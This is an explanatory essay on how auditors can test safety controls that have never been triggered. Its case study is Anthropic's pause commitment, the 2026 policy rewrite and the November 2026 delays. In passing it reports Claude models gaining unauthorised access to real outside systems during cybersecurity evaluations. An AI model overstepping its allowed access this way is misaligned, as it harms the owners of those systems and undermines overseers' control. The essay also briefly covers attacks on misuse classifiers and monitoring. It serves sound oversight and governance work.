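# Auditing Safety Controls That Have Never Been Triggered

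## Controls that wait for an event, and how auditors can test them

In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks whether an organisation does what it says it does. Much of the job is examining safeguards, which auditors call controls, usually by looking at occasions when they operated. Some controls act only when a particular event occurs, and if that event is rare or has never happened, auditors have few or no such occasions to examine. Examples include a sprinkler system, a bank's plan for a sudden loss of deposits, and a promise to stop training an AI model at a danger threshold, such as the one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made in 2023.

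Suppose an AI company has a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards and decisions. Under one rule, if tests show that a new model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, staff must stop the release and bring the matter to the board within 48 hours, and the model can't be released until the board agrees. The rule is three years old when the board asks an auditor whether it works. The auditor asks for records of each time the company used the rule, and the company has none.

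Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that an auditor look for documented instances in which the framework halted or materially altered a decision. This is a good test where such instances exist. But a control that has never been triggered has none, so the test can't distinguish a sound rule that nobody has needed from a rule that everybody ignores.

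### What it means for a control to work

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, defines a control very broadly in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024), as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. In a chain of cafés, for example, the rule that a second employee recounts the cash each night is a control.

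The chain may also have a rule that if a till is more than $200 short, the branch stops taking cash and the manager phones the owners that night. No till has ever been that short. This rule is a dormant control, meaning one whose triggering event has not occurred in the period under audit, or has never occurred. The shortfall is the control's trigger, and a real shortfall, rather than a drill, would be a demand on it. Phoning the owners is escalation, or passing a matter to people with more authority within a set time. In the AI company's rule, the action that follows is a halt, which means stopping or delaying a model's training, internal use or release, or withdrawing a model that customers already use.

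When a control is supposed to restrain the people in charge, it matters a good deal who checks it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Loosely, it is any audit that an organisation carries out on itself. In corporate governance, and in this section, it is a specific team that evaluates risk management, is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board. In the café chain, this would be an employee who visits branches and reports to the owners rather than the branch managers. A release halt stops something that senior managers probably want to happen, so an auditor who reports to them is badly placed to say that the halt would fail. Schuett warns, however, that senior management can still capture an internal audit team.

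*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two jobs that an external reviewer might do. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own framework. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, is good enough for the risks. Both can fail to show whether the company could carry out a dormant control. If the trigger has never occurred, the company complies trivially because it has never broken the rule, and an adequacy reviewer may find only that the written rule is sensible.

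Outsiders also differ widely in what they can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published two reviews of parts of the same Anthropic report within three weeks in autumn 2026. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the second, METR also had extensive non-public data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a move to "employee-like access" for METR and lists holding no equity in the company as one condition of an evaluator's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based roughly on how much auditors can see. Auditors rely on what the company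 gives them at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Access matters more than usual for a control that has never been triggered, because to confirm that an event never happened, auditors have to check everything that did happen, including whatever the company did not think to put in its report.

Financial auditing has the most exact definition of what it means for a control to work. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, requires the auditor to test both design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as described. The café's second count is poorly designed if it lets the second employee sign the slip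 without seeing the cash. Operating effectiveness is whether the right people did operate the control as described, such as whether someone recounted the cash every night in March. Auditors of technology service companies stress that a control must work throughout the audit period. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022) describes operating effectiveness as consistent operation, which a company proves with records from the whole period.

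The PCAOB standard also ranks the evidence. From weakest to strongest, an auditor can ask people, watch them, inspect documents, or independently perform the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Staff will say that they would stop the release, but because the release halt has never been triggered, the auditor has no halt to watch and no past decision to work through again. The documents describe the rule but not its use. The auditor can therefore say something about the control's design but almost nothing about its operation. This is common enough that service auditors have report wording for it.

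The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. For example, one missing permission can be enough to show that a release halt would fail, but no single check can establish that it would work.

### The seven steps of a halt

The halt is a sequence of seven steps, and quite different faults can go undiscovered in each.

1. Detect the event. Somebody has to run the right tests on the right model. If engineers keep training after the tests, the company may release a version that nobody tested. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic comparison between the evaluated model and the deployed one for this reason.
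2. Judge that the result crosses the threshold. "Substantial help to a novice" has to mean something definite before the result arrives. Homewood and colleagues worry about commitments so vague that they cover a wide range of company behaviour.
3. Notify the people who must act. The rule names a head of safety who left in the spring, and her old address still accepts mail.
4. Decide. The board has the power on paper, but five of its nine members must take part and nobody has ever tried to assemble five of them in 48 hours. Or the chief executive can approve a launch alone, and the launch system does not ask for anyone else.
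5. Carry out the halt. The company's engineers can stop their own launch. A cloud partner that already holds a copy of the model has its own launch schedule.
6. Confirm that the halt took effect. The control panel reports that somebody sent the command, which is a different fact from the model being unavailable. Some customers may still reach it through an early-access programme.
7. Decide when to resume. The rule specifies how to stop and leaves out who may restart, or on what evidence. A team under pressure could rerun the failed test until the model happens to pass.

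A rough calculation shows why the number of steps matters. If each step had a 90% chance of working and faults were independent, the chance of all seven working would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. To raise that to 95%, each step would have to work about 99.3% of the time. Real faults are surely not independent (one person's departure could break both notification and decision), and nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI company. Still, an auditor who finds the threshold well defined and the board well briefed has examined only two or three steps and should not say much about the rest.

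An organization can have good policies on paper and still fail in its day-to-day operations. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, the credit-reporting company. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

### Four explanations for an empty file

Before testing any of these steps, the auditor has to address the company's explanation for the empty folder, which is that the trigger never arose. This claim of non-occurrence is one of four explanations that fit the facts, and the only reassuring one. Even if it is true, it shows only that the control has not failed so far.

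A control may never have been triggered because the company missed the event it was waiting for. Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2026, though with security incidents rather than a halt threshold. On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

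Two details here are useful to an auditor. The gap came to light because staff were preparing records for an outsider. The wider search also found again the four incidents the company already knew about, which is some evidence that it could have found others. That evidence is limited because all four came from evaluations built by one partner and involved the same kind of misconfiguration, and a different kind of incident might leave different traces. Still, a company that claims an event never happened should at least be able to describe where it looked and give some reason to think the search would have found the event if it had happened.

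A third possibility is that the event occurred, but somebody argued that it did not count or moved the threshold. This is harder to catch because every document may be in order. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold often takes judgment, and informed people differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can have excellent reasons for revising a threshold, so a revision is not in itself a sign of evasion. The auditor needs the dated text of each version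 to judge each test result by the threshold in force on the day it arrived. It is also worth checking later results against the old threshold. If they would have crossed it, the revision is the reason the control did not trigger, and the auditor should find out who approved the change and what they knew by then.

Finally, the event may have happened without any record surviving. Executives may have settled the matter in a phone call, or the company may have deleted the records on schedule. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which a company purged key data from its incident logs under its standard retention rules before anyone investigated. The halt may have worked, but the auditor cannot tell. An organisation that cannot reconstruct the one time it needed the control has lost its best evidence of whether the control works.

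That is also why auditors should test the claim of non-occurrence first. A real demand on the control shows more about it than any rehearsal, and an auditor who goes straight to rehearsals could approve a halt that has already failed once. The search for past demands should start outside the control's own file, with raw test results, release dates, changes to the framework and interviews with the people who ran the tests. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may hold back in interviews for fear of retaliation or legal trouble. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. A finding of non-occurrence applies only to the models, thresholds and dates the auditor examined, so a new model can make it out of date within a week.

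### Four methods of testing

If auditors find no evidence against the claim that the event has never occurred, they can still test the control in four ways. These methods differ in which of the control's steps they can test and in test coverage, the share of possible faults that a test would reveal.

Design-only testing means judging the control from documents, system settings and interviews, without seeing it operate. It can cover all seven steps as written and is good at finding when a step is missing, for example when a rule has no provision for resuming.

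A readiness test checks that the people, authority, tools and resources a control needs are in place and work. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of checking whether a chain of phone calls reaches everyone within a set time. Readiness tests suit detection, notification, carrying out the halt and confirming it. They can also show whether a board could meet in time, but not what it would decide.

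In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through a scenario with a facilitator and touch no real systems. The exercise tests how people say they would judge the situation, notify others, decide what to do and resume operations, but it does not test the systems that carry out the halt.

A simulated trigger is an artificial input that makes the real system or staff respond as if the event had occurred. A simple example, also from Grance and colleagues, is cutting the power to a computer system. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, similarly distinguishes "operations-based" exercises, in which people actually start communicating and mobilising resources. A simulated trigger can check every step from the point where the input enters. If the auditor plants a fake alarming result in the company's reporting channel, this checks everything from judgment onward,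 but not the tests that should have produced a real result.

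## Anthropic's commitment to pause training, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy included a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing and releasing models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version that leaves out this promise. By Anthropic's account, the pause was never triggered because the company had introduced the safeguards for the only higher level its models had reached.

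The policy required Anthropic to protect a model with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if the model could do certain dangerous things. ASL-2 was the default. ASL-3 added protections against people misusing a model to make weapons, and against criminals and other non-state groups stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes.

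### The pause on paper

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which stayed in force almost unchanged until the 2026 rewrite, describes the pause in the most detail. Staff compare each new model with the last one they tested in full. They must run the full tests again if the new model's "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms, has grown at least fourfold, or if six months of smaller improvements have accumulated. They write up the results in a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who makes sure the company carries out the policy, use to decide whether the model is far enough below every threshold. If the company can't show that it is, the policy requires it to act as though the model has crossed one.

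If a model crossed the threshold, the company would first try to apply the ASL-3 safeguards rather than pause training. If it couldn't do that at once, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, the company would replace the model customers used with a weaker one or, if the danger was theft, delete the weights. Meanwhile, staff would monitor any other model in pretraining, the long first stage of training. If that model became as capable as the one the company could not yet secure, the company would pause its training until the ASL-3 security measures were in place and the company had established that they were sufficient.

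Design-only testing can assess much of this commitment. The trigger and the condition for resuming are both fairly specific, although Anthropic described measuring effective compute during pretraining as an open research question. The decision step is weaker. Before going ahead with a release, the chief executive and the officer had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy, but they did not need approval from either. An auditor would note that both people with the power to halt a release worked for the company that wanted to make it.

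The pause clause's detailed steps for withdrawing a model or pausing pretraining covered only models that needed ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic didn't have. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, so once it had ASL-3 safeguards in place, there was almost no situation left in which those steps would apply. The broader promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards still stood, but it had no equivalent steps for carrying it out. An auditor in late 2025 could have truthfully reported that the pause clause was in force and missed that it no longer covered the next thresholds.

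### The promise to rehearse

Those clauses do not specify who would stop a training run or how anyone would confirm that it had stopped. Anthropic dealt with this in a separate promise, headed "Readiness", to develop internal procedures for three kinds of incident: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and severe weaknesses in a released model, which might require restricting access. It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready.

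This was probably the most useful sentence in the policy for an auditor, because it committed the company to procedures and exercises whether or not a pause was ever needed. If the company kept that promise, there should be a written procedure, a date for each exercise, a list of participants, and a record of what went wrong and who fixed it. If those records are missing, the auditor can report a finding without waiting for a dangerous model.

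However, Anthropic did not set how often the exercises would happen or who had to attend, and the clause contains no promise to publish the results. A two-hour tabletop discussion among middle managers would arguably satisfy it. So would a much more demanding live exercise, such as stopping a small training run without warning the team, checking that the machines had gone idle, and restarting from a saved copy only after the right person had approved it. Only the live exercise would show whether the company can halt training, confirm the halt and control the restart.

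Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, no longer contains the promise. Its governance section has eight commitments, including briefings for the trust, a channel for reporting violations and a yearly outside review. None of them concerns procedures for a pause or exercises to rehearse one. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and an auditor would have to read that and ask for the internal procedures before concluding that the company had stopped rehearsing. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026.

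### A trigger that did operate

Anthropic did use one part of the policy in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, but the company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

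This left an auditor with a date, a Safeguards Report from the same month and working systems to examine. In the report, the company had to argue that its protections met the standard. The systems include classifiers, programs that scan what users type and what the model answers and block dangerous content. An auditor can send the classifiers forbidden requests, read the logs and check what happened when outsiders found a way round them. These checks provide evidence of operating effectiveness, which can cover months of use.

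The pause and the control that was activated both began with the same kind of testing and the same two decision-makers, so the activation is some evidence that Anthropic would treat a threshold as crossed while the facts were still unclear. But Anthropic did not have to stop anything, because its safeguards were ready, and it reported that it could introduce them at reasonable cost. The activation therefore does not show that Anthropic would pause if it might lose its place among the leading developers as a result.

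Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed one footnote about the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic therefore made the standard easier to meet in the same month it put the standard into effect. Its stated reason, repeated in the later policy's changelog, was that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and the few employees capable of stealing one would not change that risk much. This may well be right, but an auditor would still want to know when staff first proposed the change, and whether the company could have met the old wording on the day it activated the safeguards.

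### Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

The pause depended on someone declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and the people who would make that declaration had strong reasons not to. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave this as one of its justifications for the rewrite. Declaring a higher threshold crossed would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to do it, and its silence could have misled outsiders about the risk. This can happen without anyone lying, because when the evidence is ambiguous and one reading would halt the company's main business, people are likely to find the other reading more convincing.

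One threshold in version 2.1 of the policy was the ability to do the entire job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy.

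The February judgement did not necessarily spare Anthropic a pause. Crossing this threshold required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing harmful goals of their own to an acceptable level. The sabotage report presumably supplied part of that case. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was more demanding because it would have required at least the ASL-4 security standard, a defence against theft by states.

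That higher threshold depends heavily on a single estimate. Anthropic set it at two years of normal progress within one year. It calculated normal progress by multiplying three yearly gains: 4.2 times more computing power, 2.8 times better algorithms and 3 times from improvements made after the main training, which comes to about 35. Two years' progress in one would then be 35 × 35, which the company rounded to about 1,000. But the third gain was an informal estimate. If it were 2 instead of 3, normal progress would be about 23.5 times a year and the threshold would be about 550, less than half the unrounded figure.

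Anthropic kept changing the definition after the rewrite. Version 3.0 kept a single threshold, based on making two years of progress in one year. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, rather than in researchers' productivity. In July it revised the threshold again. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubled, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even faster progress. The rate has to be double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose that fastest rate was a 9-fold gain each year, and that without automated research progress would now have slowed to 3-fold. If AI keeps the rate at 9-fold, the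 threshold is not crossed, even though AI is making a very large difference. Anthropic defines it this way because it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady rate may stay steady. The company also concedes that the threshold has been hard to define.

An auditor can't settle whether a model has crossed such a line. Several things about the judgement are open to testing all the same.

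The company's own forecasts may be the best of them. Version 2.1 required staff to estimate informally how much a model's results would improve, through further training and better techniques, before the next round of tests. An auditor can compare each forecast with what happened. If the results exceed the forecasts every time, the company has been underestimating how close it was to the threshold, whether or not anyone meant to.

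An auditor can also have others repeat a past decision independently. The auditor gives the evidence behind the decision, without the conclusion, to several qualified people who have no stake in the company, and asks whether they would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. If most of them wouldn't, the auditor has learned something important even though the right answer is still unknown. The reviewers should see only the evidence available on the day of the decision, because a model looks different after a year of use.

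The internal comments on each Capability Report are also worth reading, since version 2.1 required the company to ask for feedback from teams that could see the work. The auditor can check whether objections reached the chief executive, whether the wording became more confident between drafts, and whether the standard for ruling something out was loosened as the results got worse. If staff accepted an argument for one model that they would have rejected for its predecessor, that needs an explanation. So does dropping a test shortly after a model began to pass it, though there is often a good reason, such as the test having become outdated.

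### What replaced the pause

Anthropic justified the rewrite in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by arguing that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic noted that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore split the old policy into measures it would carry out regardless of what others do and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but can't promise to follow alone. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, and kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

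Two promises to delay remain in an appendix to version 3.4, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop another. Anthropic would then delay development and release as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

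"Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the automated research threshold, so the first condition is the difficult judgement described above. The second is a judgement about other companies' unreleased models and private safety work. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Version 2.1 required the company to act if it couldn't show that a model was below the threshold. Here, the company has to act only if it has clear or strong evidence that the scenario has arrived, so uncertainty now counts against a halt.

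This makes it very easy for Anthropic to claim that the conditions for a delay have never been met, and an auditor would find the claim very hard to check. The auditor could at least ask whether anyone at the company keeps a dated assessment of what competitors have. They could also ask what evidence would count as "clear" and who would report it. If nobody is responsible for this, the commitment can't be triggered. The scenarios also leave a large gap. Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is level with one careless competitor, which is close to the situation the company gave as its reason for the rewrite.

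The new policy has a dormant control of its own, which is easier to test. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is that the company's models add little to the danger other developers already create. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then tell the board and the trust. For these decisions, the new policy is stricter than version 2.1. An auditor could check whether both bodies know they have this power, how quickly they could meet and whether they would get the underlying evidence. The trigger is again the weak point, because the people who want to proceed also write the report and could play down how much the argument about other developers mattered.

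Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to halt outside these scenarios. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, following security incidents it disclosed in July. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.) Most of this training had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or update the monitoring tools. In November, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

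The summer pause is useful evidence of how Anthropic carries out a halt and decides when to resume. An auditor could find out how long it took to stop each environment, whether any kept running by mistake, and who approved each restart. But Mills and Sabin do not connect the pause to the policy's thresholds. Managers chose to stop after something had visibly gone wrong, and they could choose how much to stop and for how long. The old commitment covered a harder case, in which a test result would require a halt before any harm occurred, perhaps against management's wishes.

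### Whether the pause was ever binding

Anthropic's commitment had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version greatly widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

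Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the change at length. According to Williams and Freund, he calls the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the version's biggest change. The dispute starts with the word "implied". His side argues that the exception shows Anthropic never promised to stop alone regardless of what others did. It also argues that no company can currently provide some of the protections the higher levels seemed to require, so keeping the old text would have meant either stopping, possibly for years, or finding ways to deny that a threshold had been crossed. Defenders of the change add that nobody can yet specify in advance when stopping alone would do good, so a fixed promise could force a costly halt that makes nobody safer.

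Critics who had relied on the promise disagree. They had understood the pause as a firm commitment, and some say that people chose jobs because of it. The main text publicly committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the wide exception was in a footnote. The critics argue that if a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the promise did not bind the company in the only circumstances that mattered.

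Williams and Freund take a position between the two. They published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI but speak only for themselves. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also criticise the company for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it be open about this than make a promise it would not keep. They value the new Risk Reports and roadmap, but point out that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

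The critics seem right about what the text led people to expect, and Karnofsky seems right that it gave the company a way out. An auditor can learn more from how the commitment ended. Anthropic used the ordinary procedure for changing the policy, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. It did not invoke the exception, which would have required it to admit publicly that the risk was serious. The procedure for changing the policy was as much a part of the control as the thresholds. A test of the pause in 2025 that covered only the thresholds and the training systems would have missed the procedure that ended it.

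An auditor could therefore have asked in advance what it would take to remove the promise. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to publish a new version before it took effect but set no minimum notice, and the company announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force. Version 3.4 allows publication on the effective date. A waiting period of, say, 60 days would give employees and outsiders a chance to object before the company could act under the new rules, though a board could still drop a commitment.

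### The yearly compliance review

Since version 2.x, Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. In both version 2.1 and version 3.4, the review covers procedural compliance and not substantive outcomes. The reviewer might check that staff finished the tests on time, that the right people received the reports and that the board approved changes to the policy, but would not assess whether the company judged a threshold correctly or set it in a sensible place. Anthropic also does not promise in the clause to publish the results.

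In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found four shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that the model was a safe distance below the threshold. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

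The last two findings are more serious for the pause than the missed deadline, because a test that underestimates a model can keep the pause from ever being triggered. A reviewer who checked only whether procedures were followed might record that the company had run its evaluations and miss the underestimate. All four findings concern scheduled activities, and none could concern the pause itself, because it had never been triggered.

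Under version 2.1, there was one way around this. The promise to write and rehearse pause procedures was a procedural commitment that applied every year. If it was on the list of "main" commitments, which the company expected to revise with experience, a reviewer could have asked for the procedure and the records of the exercises and reported any that were missing or out of date. Version 3.4 keeps the yearly review but not the promise to rehearse, so a reviewer can find the company fully compliant without checking whether its staff know how to stop a training run.

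## Anthropic's decision to delay training and release in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it was voluntarily delaying both training and release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented the delays as first steps towards rules he wants the United States to make law. Auditors can examine these delays as real halts, though they are not the kind the old policy promised.

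### Four measures

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better security and better alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's paragraph about the delay. Amodei adds there that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

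Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because it thought its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. The pause will last until the classifiers improve. Separately, the company delayed the full internal deployment of one model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on both decisions.

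The remaining measure is an experimental waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model in research on making later models more capable.

Some press reports conflated the training and release delays. CyberScoop described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, opened with a release pause before describing the training delay. An auditor who made the same mistake would expect a release decision in January, but that date applies only to pretraining.

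### Choosing to halt and having to halt

The three delays are discretionary halts, in which managers decide whether, when and for how long to stop. In a committed halt, a rule set in advance requires the company to stop when a stated condition occurs, even if managers would by then prefer to continue. If the café chain closes a branch one quiet Monday to check the tills, the owners learn that it can close a branch, but much less about whether the manager would stop taking cash on the busiest Saturday of the year because one till was $210 short.

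The November delay is better evidence that Anthropic is able to hold back training than that it would obey a costly trigger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider initially gives each a 50% chance of being true. If a company with the ability has an 80% chance of making such a delay, and one without it has a 5% chance, the delay raises the outsider's confidence in the ability from 50% to 94%. But a company that would ignore a costly trigger might still delay voluntarily, since it could choose a convenient time and gain goodwill. If its chance of doing so is 60%, against 80% for a company that would obey, the outsider's confidence that Anthropic would obey rises only from 50% to 57%.

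Even as evidence of ability, the delay is incomplete, because Anthropic postponed the start of a run, which is simpler than stopping one already under way on thousands of machines. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his commentary on the February rewrite, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic had dropped the mechanisms that kept it physically able to pause, and that it might no longer even consider pausing. The November delay largely resolves the second worry but does little to show that Anthropic could stop a run in progress.

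The delay is stronger evidence of willingness if Anthropic gave up a lot for it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much lower estimate. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day.

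The staff transfers may be better evidence, because they are harder to present as an ordinary gap between projects. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Anthropic had also delayed a model before. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). This history makes it harder to argue that commercial pressure always wins, but managers chose to delay in these cases too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and considers the safety standard it sets for the industry "still woefully inadequate".

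The release pause comes closest to a committed halt. Anthropic held back launches after the classifiers were judged to fall short of a standard. An auditor could treat the pause as something like a real demand on a release control if the standard was written down before that judgment. If staff worked out the standard afterwards, the pause was another discretionary halt.

Anthropic may also have been near a written trigger, the automated research threshold in its current policy. In an assessment published on November 5, the evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was much of the reason, according to ABC News. The policy measures doubled progress against a different baseline, but METR's estimate is close enough that an auditor should ask whether anyone at Anthropic considered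 declaring the threshold crossed that autumn, and what they concluded.

### What an auditor could check

The auditor should start with the standard that Anthropic had not met. It could be a list of security controls and test scores, or just a feeling among executives that things weren't good enough yet. The auditor should ask for any written version and its edit history. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is a lot of work, but nobody can tell how close the company is to its standard without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain.

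The standard for classifiers should be easier to test. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, Anthropic describes an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers. In the company's tests, the system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. An auditor could run the same attacks on the classifiers from before the pause and on those Anthropic cites as its reason for ending the pause.

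The decision record for the training delay should show who proposed it, who approved it and when. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public sham would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. An auditor can check the suspicion without a whistleblower. Planning documents from before anyone proposed the delay should give the original start date, and records of chips and training data should show whether the team could have kept to it. If the chips were not due until mid-December, the real delay was much shorter than six weeks.

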